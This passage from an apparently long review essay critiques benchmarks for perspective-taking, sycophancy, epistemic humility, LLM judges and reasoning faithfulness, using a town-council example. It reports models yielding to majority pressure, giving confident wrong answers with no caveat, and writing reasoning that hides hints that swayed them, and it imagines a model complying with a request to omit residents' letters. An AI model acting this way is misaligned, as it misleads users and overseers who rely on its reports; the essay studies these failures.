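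*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that more capable models gave way 41.5 per cent of the time when everyone else disagreed with them on a moral question, compared with 91.5 per cent for less capable models. Oddly, three of the five more capable models were most confident when they had one ally against a majority, and less confident when everyone agreed with them. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that agents that yielded to a majority still represented their original premise internally, so a model that gives way may keep its original view in some sense.

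### MEDLEY-BENCH: revising alone, then in company

If a model changes its answer after seeing other people's, it may have given way, or it may have found a flaw in its reasoning that it would have found anyway on a second look. Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues (2026), in *MEDLEY-BENCH*, separate these by letting the model revise its answer privately first. Their 130 cases cover medical diagnosis, computer faults, code review, software architecture and statistics, and each contains five claims to assess. The model goes through three steps:

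- It analyses the case alone and gives each claim one of five confidence levels.
- It rereads its analysis with three questions: which claim it is least sure of, what the strongest argument against its most confident claim is, and whether it has contradicted itself. Then it revises.
- It receives its original analysis again, along with eight anonymous analyses by other models and a summary of the majority view on each claim. Then it revises once more.

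The difference between the first two answers measures self-revision, and the difference between the last two measures the influence of others.

In a check on five models, the models revised 96 per cent of claims when asked the three questions, compared with 37 per cent without them. A model that revises almost everything when prompted to look for weaknesses may not be good at finding them. Abtahi and colleagues accept that they mainly measure whether models reconsider claims when prompted, and that a model may not do so without the questions.

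The study tested 35 models in March and April 2026. The overall score combines how sensibly a model updates its confidence, how it responds to the other analyses and how well it explains itself. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model tested, came first with 62.2. GPT-5.4 came thirteenth with 58.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fifteenth with 58.5. The lowest score was 30.2, from a very small model, and the next lowest was 49.4. There is no human score for comparison.

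One hundred of the cases have no single right answer, so the scoring relies on the majority view of 28 other models, which three more models checked. On the most heavily weighted measure of response to others, a model earns 0.6 to 1 point per claim for moving towards a majority view that passed this check, 0.3 for holding its position despite strong pressure, and 0.2 for moving away. A model with good reasons for a minority view would therefore score lower for keeping it than for moving towards the majority, although the researchers chose these cases because they are open to more than one reading.

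### Arguments or headcounts?

The most useful part of the benchmark is a follow-up test on eleven of the models. Abtahi and colleagues took the 30 cases with known answers and reversed the summary of what most analysts thought, but left the eight analyses unchanged. A model that relies on the arguments should score about the same as before, while one that relies on the reported majority view should change its answers and therefore its score.

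By this measure, Gemini 3 Flash (a change of −0.2 points), Claude Haiku 4.5 (+0.2) and GPT-4.1 Nano (−1.5) mostly followed arguments, while Mistral Small 3.1 (+11.6) and Qwen3-8B (+7.3) followed headcounts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed by +4.3 points, so following headcounts isn't limited to small models.

The researchers think the false summary raised these models' scores because it contradicted the analyses and forced the models to reason for themselves. A simpler explanation is that the cases contain persuasive mistakes that misled most of the analysts, so the inverted summary sometimes pointed to the right answer. A model that kept following the summary would then score higher without reasoning any better. The published changes don't match the differences between the published scores (Mistral's rose from 52.1 to 61.5, which is 9.4 points), but the same two models still gain the most if we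 subtract the scores ourselves.

How models explained their revisions in the ordinary test also predicted the result. Models that referred to what most analysts thought had the largest score increases when the summary was false, while those that cited specific arguments were more stable. The correlation was strong (0.82 in absolute value), but it comes from only eleven hand-picked models and needs to be replicated.

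### Does scale improve evaluation but not control?

The paper's subtitle says that scale "buys evaluation but not control". Evaluation here means judging the quality of reasoning, and control means adjusting one's approach and resisting unjustified pressure. The benchmark's own results don't support this:

| Model | Evaluation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.3 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2 | 67.1 |
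| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.7 | 76.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.9 | 80.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 62.2 | 73.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 68.4 | 79.4 |

Control and evaluation rise together in all three model families. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, control rises by 9.5 points and evaluation by only 1.5, which is the reverse of the headline finding. There are exceptions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which beats the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it does so on both abilities.

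The two abilities are correlated because the benchmark barely distinguishes them. Model judges rated each response on ten dimensions, which Abtahi and colleagues grouped into four abilities: monitoring, control, evaluation and self-regulation. A single general factor explains 80 per cent of the variance between models on the ten dimensions, so a high score on one ability strongly predicts high scores on the others. At most a fifth of the variance can reflect differences between the four abilities, and some of that must be noise. The researchers call the factor general articulation, and it may be little more than how well the model writes about its reasoning.

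To recover the differences, they subtracted each model's average from its ratings, which shows only what a model is relatively good or bad at. They report that evaluation was the weakest ability in every model after this adjustment, but in their figures, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are both weaker at self-regulation than at evaluation. If nearly all models score low on evaluation, the judges may also be marking it more strictly than the other abilities.

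A narrower version of the headline holds up: in the series from GPT-4.1 Nano through Mini and GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, the bigger and newer models described their reasoning better but did not change their minds more sensibly. The score for how well a model explains itself rises steadily from 55.9 to 70.6. The score for updating confidence goes 54.2, 60.3, 57.2, 53.7, and the score for responding to others falls slightly overall. Fixed rules, rather than judges, produce all of the score for updating confidence and most of the score for responding to others.

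### When the evidence conflicts

Agents often encounter disagreement in documents rather than in other people's opinions. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when a source contradicts another source or what the model already believes. It divides epistemic humility, the willingness to recognise and communicate one's uncertainty, into three behaviours: identifying the conflict, trying to resolve it (by another search, for example), and escalating it by telling the user about any doubt that remains.

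Some tasks supplied two passages with contradictory answers. Others were long research questions that the underlying model had confidently answered wrong from memory, so the agent was likely to find evidence against that answer. The agents included Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenHands running GPT-5.

On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, Claude Code scored 90 per cent at identifying conflicts but answered 55 per cent of the conflict questions correctly. It mentioned no uncertainty in any of its roughly fifty wrong answers. If the council's model worked like this, it might detect that two surveys give different figures for how many residents need taxis, then report one figure without a caveat.

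Across agents and tasks, escalation was less common where accuracy was higher. Sun and colleagues suggest an incentive similar to the one described earlier for reasoning models, in which training and leaderboards reward a confident guess over an admission of doubt. Selection could also contribute, because when an agent is usually right, its remaining mistakes may be those where the evidence was most convincingly misleading.

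Agents were given a short extra instruction to consider other readings and name unresolved conflicts. With it, GPT-5 expressed uncertainty in 60.7 per cent of its wrong answers on MoNaCo, a set of questions that require many documents, up from 1.6 per cent without it. Its accuracy fell from 30.1 to 23.2 per cent. Most of the other agents also expressed more uncertainty and became less accurate.

The escalation score counts only wrong answers, so it can't confirm what looks like a large gain in humility. An agent that added "I may be mistaken" to everything would score 100 per cent, but its warnings, like the constant 90 per cent confidence of Cacioli's imaginary model, would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. To tell whether GPT-5 could identify its doubtful answers, we would need to know how often it also hedged when it was right.

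Some of the figures are also weakly supported. Claude Code's 50 per cent escalation rate on another set, GAIA, is based on only two wrong answers. The model judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 72 per cent of a sample of 50 final answers.

### Disputes without an answer key

Sun and colleagues deliberately chose conflicts with a known answer, because admitting doubt is clearly right when a model's belief is false. In an open-ended dispute, they note, the same hedge could be humility or sycophancy, and an observer may be unable to tell which.

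The council faces both kinds of question. If the model predicts that fewer than forty residents will apply for taxi permits, the council can check this by counting the applications. But no outcome can settle whether the model is right that access matters more than café tables. Neither calibration nor meta-d′ is meaningful for that judgment, because both require sorting answers into right and wrong.

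Perspectival metacognition, the coordination of several and perhaps incompatible perspectives, also requires abilities that a confidence score doesn't measure. One is recognizing when a perspective is missing. A model could be perfectly calibrated about traffic without recognizing that nobody has asked the delivery drivers for their view. Another is keeping its own view separate from the views it describes. Steyvers and Peters cite evidence that models are worse than people at this when interpreting a speaker's uncertain statements.

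Parts of the ability can still be checked against known answers. A researcher could ask the model whether most residents with limited mobility would accept the permit scheme, record its confidence, and then ask the residents. Their answers would establish what they think, but not how much weight the council should give their views. A researcher could also remove every letter written by one affected group and check whether the model identifies the missing group.

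The inverted-consensus test is harder to apply to a town's decisions than to medical cases. The number of analysts who favour a diagnosis matters only as evidence about what is wrong with the patient, but the number of residents who want something is also a reason to do it. If forty residents each sign a copy of the same letter asking the town to close a dangerous street, the extra copies add almost no evidence that the street is dangerous, but they show that forty people want it closed.

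## Do the tests measure what they claim to measure?

Suppose two companies each offer the council a model with high benchmark scores. The council needs to know whether those scores come from abilities it can use, because a model may also score well if it saw the questions in training or writes in a way the judge rewards.

### Leaked questions

Psychology's classic tests appear in textbooks, papers and web pages, so they are also in the text that language models learn from. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 21 models knew four questionnaires about personality, values and morals. The researchers hid the most informative word of each item (such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved") and asked the models to supply it. The models recovered the word 39 per cent of the time on average, and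 GPT-5 did so 79 per cent of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5 which score to aim for, it missed by 0.1 points on average, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7.

The fact that models can produce a target result on a questionnaire when asked doesn't show that they do so unasked, and they may only need to understand the questions well to do it. But a questionnaire works badly on anyone who knows what each answer will reveal, which is also a problem when job applicants take personality tests.

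The usual remedy for false-belief stories is to keep the structure and replace the content. The popcorn story, an example in *Understanding Large Language Models*, has four parts: what the bag holds, a wrong label, a reason the character can't see inside, and a question about what she thinks is there. A new version could go like this. A crate in the town hall basement holds bollards, but its label reads "road signs". The lid is nailed down. Priya, who started work today, reads the label. What does she think is in the crate?

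New content only partly solves the problem. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) warns that models may do well on variants of the Sally and Anne story because the variants keep its familiar structure. A model that has learned the rule "people believe the label" will answer "road signs" without considering Priya. The item therefore needs a second version in which the rule gives the wrong answer. In this version, Priya packed the crate herself last week, and a colleague later stuck on the wrong label. The right answer is now "bollards", and a model should get credit only if it answers both versions correctly.

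People should take both versions too, since they failed half of the altered stories in the study by Strachan and colleagues. Testers also need to keep the items private, because a published item may end up in the next model's training data.

### Do model judges agree with people?

To check a model judge, researchers compare its verdicts with people's. The simplest measure is how often they agree. Cohen's kappa corrects this for luck:

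$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the judge and the person agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers. They report that raw agreement of 85 per cent corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48.

Correcting for chance agreement probably explains only part of that drop. If people preferred each answer equally often, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and kappa would be 0.70. The rest of the drop may come from ties, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, the judges agreed with people least where people saw no clear winner, and a test of balanced judgment should contain many such cases.

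Correlation, another common measure, can hide errors on individual answers. If a judge marks every answer one point too low, its scores still correlate perfectly with human scores. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also passed a stricter test of agreement on individual answers.

A correlation between rankings can be even more misleading. OvertonBench's automated judge has a reported rank correlation of 0.88 with people, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues calculated this by replacing one model's human ratings at a time with the judge's and keeping the human ratings for the other seven. If the judge's scores are used to rank all eight models, the correlation falls to about 0.26, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. On individual ratings, the judge's correlation with people was 0.66, barely better than the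 0.64 from predicting each rating as the average of the same person's ratings of the other models.

### Which people?

A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans the researchers asked. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with those of three experts and at 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers.

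Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the others', so they weren't answering at random. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Those ratings varied with the news article but hardly at all with which system had summarised it, so perhaps the crowdworkers were partly rating the story. Neither panel is necessarily right, but a company that reports only one panel's figure gives a misleading picture of its judge.

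Telling a judge whose views to adopt doesn't reliably fix this. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate how polite, intimate or offensive various texts were. By default, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. The researchers then told the models to answer as members of particular groups. For post-trained models, the average effect was close to zero, with ratings moving closer to those of some groups and further from those of others. The largest loss was for Black raters, whose ratings the models matched less closely when told to answer as a Black person.

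The models' scores exaggerated some real differences between groups and showed others that barely exist. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored texts 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but telling the models to answer as a Black person raised their scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet telling the models to answer as a woman raised their scores by 0.039. The study didn't cover disability, but a council that asks an AI judge to grade an essay "as a resident with limited mobility would" may get a caricature of that resident, and good average agreement with human raters would not reveal it.

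### A fair comparison with a human rater

Researchers often compare the judge's ratings with the median of several people's ratings, then compare that agreement with how well individual people agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this favours the judge, because a median is less erratic than one person's rating. The paper instead compares each person with the median of the *other* people, separately for items on which people agreed and items on which they didn't.

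They applied this to three software tasks, including rating the notes that programmers attach to their code changes. The best judges from earlier studies scored below the human baseline overall, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on them.

On some contested items, a judge appeared to beat the human panel. But when the researchers put a human rater in the judge's place for one of the tasks, that person appeared to beat the panel too. This happened because an item counts as contested only if the panel disagreed about it, which gives anyone outside the panel an advantage. Perspective tests consist largely of contested items, so this advantage matters when interpreting their results.

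Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were worth about as much as two independent ones. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges and three human annotators scored how comprehensive legal reasoning was. The judges agreed with each other far more than the humans did (0.41 against 0.09), yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average. The 0.09 probably understates how much the humans agreed, because they usually gave scores within one point of each other, and this kind of measure is low when scores barely vary. Even so, the judges' agreement is clearly poor evidence that they were right.

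### Length and style

The evidence on whether judges favour long answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of a chatbot's answer and the judge's verdict. But in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74 per cent of the pairs that had a winner. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) also reports a length bias in all five of the 2026 judges it covers.

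The studies used different texts and prompts, and a high win rate for long answers is hard to interpret because a longer answer may be better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by comparing an answer with a padded version that adds words but no content, and with a shortened version that leaves something out. A good judge should prefer the full answer to the shortened one, but should not prefer the padded answer to the original. Claude behaved this way. Three other judges chose the fuller answer over the shortened one most or all of the time but also favoured padding, so they responded to both quality and length.

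A model that judges consistently can still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when retested, yet it chose the answer in one position about 69 per cent of the time, even though each answer appeared in both positions. This position bias has nearly disappeared in the 2026 judges studied in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, but emotional tone and appeals to authority still sway them.

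Perspective tests may reward language that only sounds balanced. Researchers could check this by adapting the padding test, adding "others may see this differently" to an essay without adding any other view and seeing whether its score rises. Fixing the criteria in advance also helps. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges were more consistent when they wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every answer.

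### Right answers and the reasons for them

Even when a test correctly marks an answer as right, the score doesn't show how the model reached it. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compared false-belief stories with stories about false photographs. If someone photographs Sally's sandwich on the table before Anne moves it, the photograph becomes out of date, like Sally's belief, but no mind is involved. The researchers found components inside Qwen2.5-14B that track the mismatch between a representation and the world, and these worked similarly for beliefs and photographs.

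The study doesn't rule out that the model also uses mechanisms specific to beliefs. Using the general mechanism is still legitimate, since noticing that a picture of the world is out of date is a large part of tracking a false belief. But to predict what the shopkeeper will do, a model also has to connect her belief with what she wants, which questions about photographs don't require.

A model's written reasoning shows how it reached an answer only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it includes the factors that influenced the answer. To test this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as the user's own opinion. If the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

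In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on twelve open reasoning models and found rates from 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). When the hint appealed to the user's opinion, the models acknowledged it 53.9 per cent of the time on average. So if a model sides with the café owner because he is the one asking, it may discuss only pavement widths in its reasoning.

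These figures don't show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026, because the results depend too much on the scoring method. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. A keyword search also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but a simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a resident who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

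A better check is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. They found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. In the council example, a tester could insert a false statement that the resident's building has a garage on an open road, then let the model continue. If the model still recommends taxi permits without correcting the mistake, its concern about access probably wasn't what led to the recommendation.

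But it may be unfair to expect a perfect report of the process. Johnson and colleagues note that, on one view of the human mind, people also infer their reasons afterwards from what they did. Such explanations can be wrong but still useful, because someone who states a reason publicly is under pressure to act on it later.

### One ability or several?

Johnson and colleagues treat the six perspectival strategies as a related set, and this report's title implies that reasoning across perspectives is a single ability. If it is, models that are good at tracking beliefs should also tend to be good at covering a range of opinions, reasoning within cultures and identifying their own limits. A brief search found no study that measures all four in the same models and correlates the scores.

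Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because newer and larger models tend to be better at most things. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance. Of the earlier analyses summarised in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), one found a general factor that explained 65.6 per cent of the variance, while another, with only 29 models, found several correlated abilities instead.

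Suppose that belief tracking ($a$) and coverage ($b$) each correlate at 0.8 with general capability ($g$). The two would then correlate at $0.8\times0.8=0.64$ even if they had nothing else in common. To find out whether they share anything more, researchers can calculate the partial correlation:

$$r_{ab\cdot g}=\frac{r_{ab}-r_{ag}\,r_{bg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ag}^2)(1-r_{bg}^2)}}.$$

If the observed correlation is 0.75, the partial correlation is $(0.75-0.64)/0.36$, or about 0.31. Even a correlation this high would therefore be only modest evidence of a shared ability to handle perspectives.

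There are signs that a model can have one of these abilities without another. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), some recent models that didn't reason before answering matched people at tracking what a teammate knew, but failed a task about their own knowledge. The best reasoning models were nearly perfect on both tasks, so these tasks can no longer show whether the abilities are separate in those models. Two tests of the same ability may also give different results, as OmniToM's two belief tests did for Gemma-3 27B.

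A proper study would need at least two tests of each ability, with different formats. If the same model judge scores both coverage and metacognition, the scores may correlate because the judge rates the same kind of prose highly in both, which could explain MEDLEY-BENCH's general factor. Unreliable tests, in contrast, hide real correlations. A cultural survey whose results change when the options are reordered can't correlate strongly with anything, even if the underlying abilities are closely linked.

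Until someone does such a study, describing scores narrowly is safer. *Theory Trace Card* (2026) warns against generalising from a test without stating the theory behind it. For instance, a benchmark about avoiding harm reflects one account of morality, so a high score doesn't show good moral reasoning in general.

### What Johnson and colleagues propose

Johnson and colleagues recommend detailed scenarios to supply the context that wisdom depends on. A one-paragraph dilemma leaves out most of that context. They also want evaluators to score both a choice and the reasons for it. Calibration tests don't score reasons, and tasks from psychology experiments usually record only outcomes and provide little context.

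The evidence on judges and faithfulness raises problems for both proposals. Longer scenarios give raters more to disagree about, and a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. The proposals accept model judges that agree with human raters, but this condition also looks too weak. Narayanan's results suggest that a judge should agree with each relevant group of people, on individual answers as well as on average.

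A scenario could test the AI system's own conduct. For example, a mayor might ask a town council's model to summarise residents' letters but omit those that mention taxis, so that a vote goes smoothly. A model that writes wisely about other people's conflicts might still comply. Johnson and colleagues argue that no benchmark can replace experience in the world, so institutions should integrate these systems slowly.

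### A combined test for the car-free streets

The council could combine these ideas in one test, using a real proposal too recent to be in any model's training data. Before running it, the testers would survey residents and record who had received which information. They would need to recruit extra residents with limited mobility, since a random sample of 60 people might include only two or three.

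| Score | What the model does | What the testers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | States what particular residents know, and forecasts the number of permit applications | Records of who received which letter, and the later count |
| Coverage | Lists the positions residents hold | Residents' own statements, with a separate figure for invented positions |
| Fidelity | Predicts each group's answers and writes its case | That group's survey answers and ratings |
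| Judgment | Recommends a plan, with reasons, for several versions of the case | Which changes should alter the plan, and ratings from residents and planners |
| Self-knowledge | States its confidence in each checkable claim and names any missing group | The accuracy results, and the letters that testers withheld |

For fidelity, the testers could use the measure that Occhipinti and colleagues applied to judges. On a five-point question,

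$$s=1-\frac{\text{EMD}}{4},$$

where EMD (earth mover's distance) is another name for the Wasserstein distance, here counted in steps along the scale. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose 40 per cent of residents with limited mobility strongly oppose the closure, and the other four answers, in order, get 20, 10, 10 and 20 per cent. By default, the model predicts 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent. When told to answer as this group, it predicts 80, 20, 0, 0 and 0 per cent, and its score falls from 0.825 to 0.675. The instruction correctly raises the predicted share of residents who strongly oppose the closure, but it also reduces the predicted share who support it to zero.

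To test judgment, the versions of the case would include the second entrance and the sadder letter from the earlier example, and the mayor's request. Several residents and planners would rate the reasons, and the testers would publish each group's ratings separately instead of averaging them.

The five scores should stay separate, because an average could make two models look equally good when the council can work around the weaknesses of only one. If a model has poor coverage but good self-knowledge, officials can ask residents which positions are missing. But if a model has poor fidelity and high confidence, officials shouldn't let it speak for anyone.

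A good result would justify a small trial. On the first street, the model could write its forecasts and summary while officials read every letter without seeing its work. They could then compare the two accounts, show both to the residents, and decide whether the model should help plan the second street.

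## Does considering several perspectives make answers more accurate?

Some of the council's questions have right answers. Suppose it wants to know how many taxi trips a day the residents of the closed street will need, and the number will turn out to be 100. It could collect several forecasts and average them. For any set of estimates,

$$(\bar x-T)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-T)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2,$$

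where $T$ is the true value, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the estimates and $\bar x$ is their average. In words, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the estimates. To prove it, write each error $x_i-T$ as $(x_i-\bar x)+(\bar x-T)$, then square and average. The cross terms cancel because deviations from an average add up to zero.

| Forecasts | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
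|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 110 | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| 80 and 90 | 250 | 25 | 225 |
| 80 and 200 | 5,200 | 3,600 | 1,600 |

The individual forecasts in the first two rows miss by the same amounts, 20 and 10. Because 80 and 110 miss in opposite directions, their average is off by only 5. The average of 80 and 90 is off by 15, so the council would have done better to use the 90 alone. The third row shows that disagreement isn't valuable in itself, because a wild guess adds more error than variance.

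Considering several perspectives helps when their errors differ. If one model forecasts as both a taxi driver and a resident, both forecasts may depend on the same mistaken belief about how many people can't walk far. If the errors of every pair of roles have a correlation of 0.8, averaging can remove at most a fifth of the expected squared error, however many roles it includes.

People can get some of this benefit alone. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) had people estimate the dates of historical events, then assume the first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy more than it did for people who simply guessed twice, but less than averaging with someone else's estimate.

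For answers that aren't numbers, a majority vote works similarly. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, the majority of nine independent attempts is right 73 per cent of the time. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 27 per cent of the time, so voting makes a systematic error worse.

### Voices in a model's reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning may already consider several perspectives without being told to. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models do better partly because they simulate a conversation between different perspectives, not just because they write more.

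The six models worked through 8,262 problems in logic, maths, science and other areas. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro then counted four conversational behaviours in their reasoning: asking a question and answering it, shifting to another approach, conflict between approaches ("Wait, that can't be right"), and reconciling them. Even after controlling for length, DeepSeek-R1 was 21 percentage points more likely to shift approach repeatedly than DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. QwQ-32B was 38 points more likely than its non-reasoning counterpart.

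The judge also divided each piece of reasoning into voices and described each voice's personality and expertise. When DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge found seven voices, including one that proposed wordings and one that objected when a wording added a new idea. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a blog post, estimates from the study's charts that reasoning models averaged 2.9 voices and the other models 1.4.

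To check the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates without speaker labels. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the real numbers. It assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this check doesn't show how often the judge would find two speakers in text by one person who keeps correcting herself. That is the most worrying mistake here, because "wait, that can't be right" may simply be how one person writes when she finds an error. More generally, Ibrahim and Cheng warn in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* that describing models in human terms can build unexamined assumptions into research.

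So far this evidence is only correlational. Conversational behaviour was more common in reasoning models and on harder problems, and in a statistical model it accounted for over 20 per cent of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy. But a habit of checking for errors could produce both the conversational wording and the right answers.

### Strengthening a conversational feature

Kim and colleagues therefore tried changing the behaviour directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, they picked a feature that becomes active on words such as "Oh!" when a speaker is surprised or realises something. They strengthened or weakened this feature while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers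 to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4, a player can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 problems from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent and made all four conversational behaviours more common. Weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent and made all four behaviours less common.

This shows that the feature affects accuracy, but not that the conversation does. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its result against the target about six more times per problem. Checking is particularly useful in Countdown, where a model can recognise a wrong answer by doing the sum, and it would help even without a conversation between perspectives. The blog post also notes that some unknown internal process could produce both the dialogue and the better reasoning.

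The doubling is also weak evidence of how much conversation helps in general, because the researchers selected this feature by hand. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features improved accuracy only about 4 points more than strengthening randomly chosen non-conversational ones.

### Training on dialogues

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, on Countdown. They rewarded it for right answers and correct formatting, but not for conversation. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent over 250 training steps. The model increasingly asked itself questions and contrasted approaches, but reconciliation hardly increased. It seems to have learned to abandon one approach for another rather than combine them, so this is not much like the viewpoint balancing that Johnson and colleagues describe.

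The researchers then repeated the same training on copies of the model that they had first prepared in different ways. One copy learned from several hundred dialogues in which two to four characters solved Countdown problems together. Another learned from solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. At step 40 of the training, the dialogue copy scored 38 per cent and the single-voice copy 28 per cent. The unprepared model scored about 6 per cent, according to the blog post.

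This is the best causal evidence in the study, because the researchers varied the format of the examples. But the formats may differ in more than the number of voices. In the sample dialogue, one character reaches 20 instead of 32 and another starts to recalculate, while the sample monologue goes straight to the solution. The copy trained on dialogues may have learned faster because its examples included recoveries from mistakes. Training a copy on monologues with the same false starts would test this.

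It is also unclear how long the advantage lasts. The main text says that models trained on dialogues end up more accurate, but the caption to the learning curves says that both versions eventually converge. According to the blog post, the curves converge for Qwen but not for Llama-3.2-3B, on which Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment. At step 150, the Llama copy trained on dialogues scored 40 per cent and the copy trained on a single voice scored about 18 per cent.

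Preparing a model with Countdown dialogues also helped it learn to spot false political headlines. However, it was compared with an unprepared model, so single-voice examples might have helped as much. No independent group appears to have repeated any of these experiments.

### Prompting for several approaches

A simpler approach is to ask for several perspectives. *DiPT* (Just, Dabas and colleagues, 2024) prompted GPT-4 Turbo to consider each option of a multiple-choice question in turn, or to try several methods on an open one. For example, models often failed to add all the whole numbers from −27 up to, but not including, 27. One method is to notice that the numbers from −26 to 26 sum to zero, which leaves −27.

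Adding this instruction to three existing prompting methods raised accuracy by up to 6 points across four sets of questions. It also made answers more stable. When the researchers reworded questions about everyday situations, accuracy fell from 79 to 70 per cent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but only from 82 to 80 per cent with the added instruction. They also report that models trained on explanations from several perspectives did better than those trained on single explanations.

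These are perspectives only in a loose sense, since the "symmetry method" is not a viewpoint that anyone holds. Just and colleagues also compared their prompt with other single prompts. Considering four options takes more computation than considering one, so a fairer comparison would run the ordinary prompt several times and use the most common answer.

*Perspective Transition of Large Language Models for Solving Subjective Tasks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared its method with voting. The method prompts the model to choose whichever approach it rates most likely to work: answering directly, answering as an expert, or simulating a discussion between other people. On twelve tasks, including recognising metaphors, sarcasm and dark humour, the method averaged 64.1 per cent with Llama-3-8B, compared with 60.0 for voting. It did better than voting on nine of the tasks, with the largest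 gain on metaphors (81.8 per cent compared with 65.9). It also needed only one response per question, so it probably used less computation.

This is some evidence that considering several perspectives helps, at least for questions of interpretation. But the model considers three perspectives and answers from one of them, so the benefit may come from choosing a suitable prompt for each question rather than from combining views.

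### Debate or a majority vote?

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, a majority vote usually decides the final answer. So if a debate is more accurate than a single answer, the vote may be the reason.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this in *Debate or Vote* by having five copies vote on their first answers without debate. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

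| Model | One copy | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

Voting was more accurate than debate, even though it used fewer responses. For Qwen, however, the gap comes entirely from arithmetic. On the other six benchmarks, the same form of debate averaged 73.4 per cent and voting averaged 73.2 per cent.

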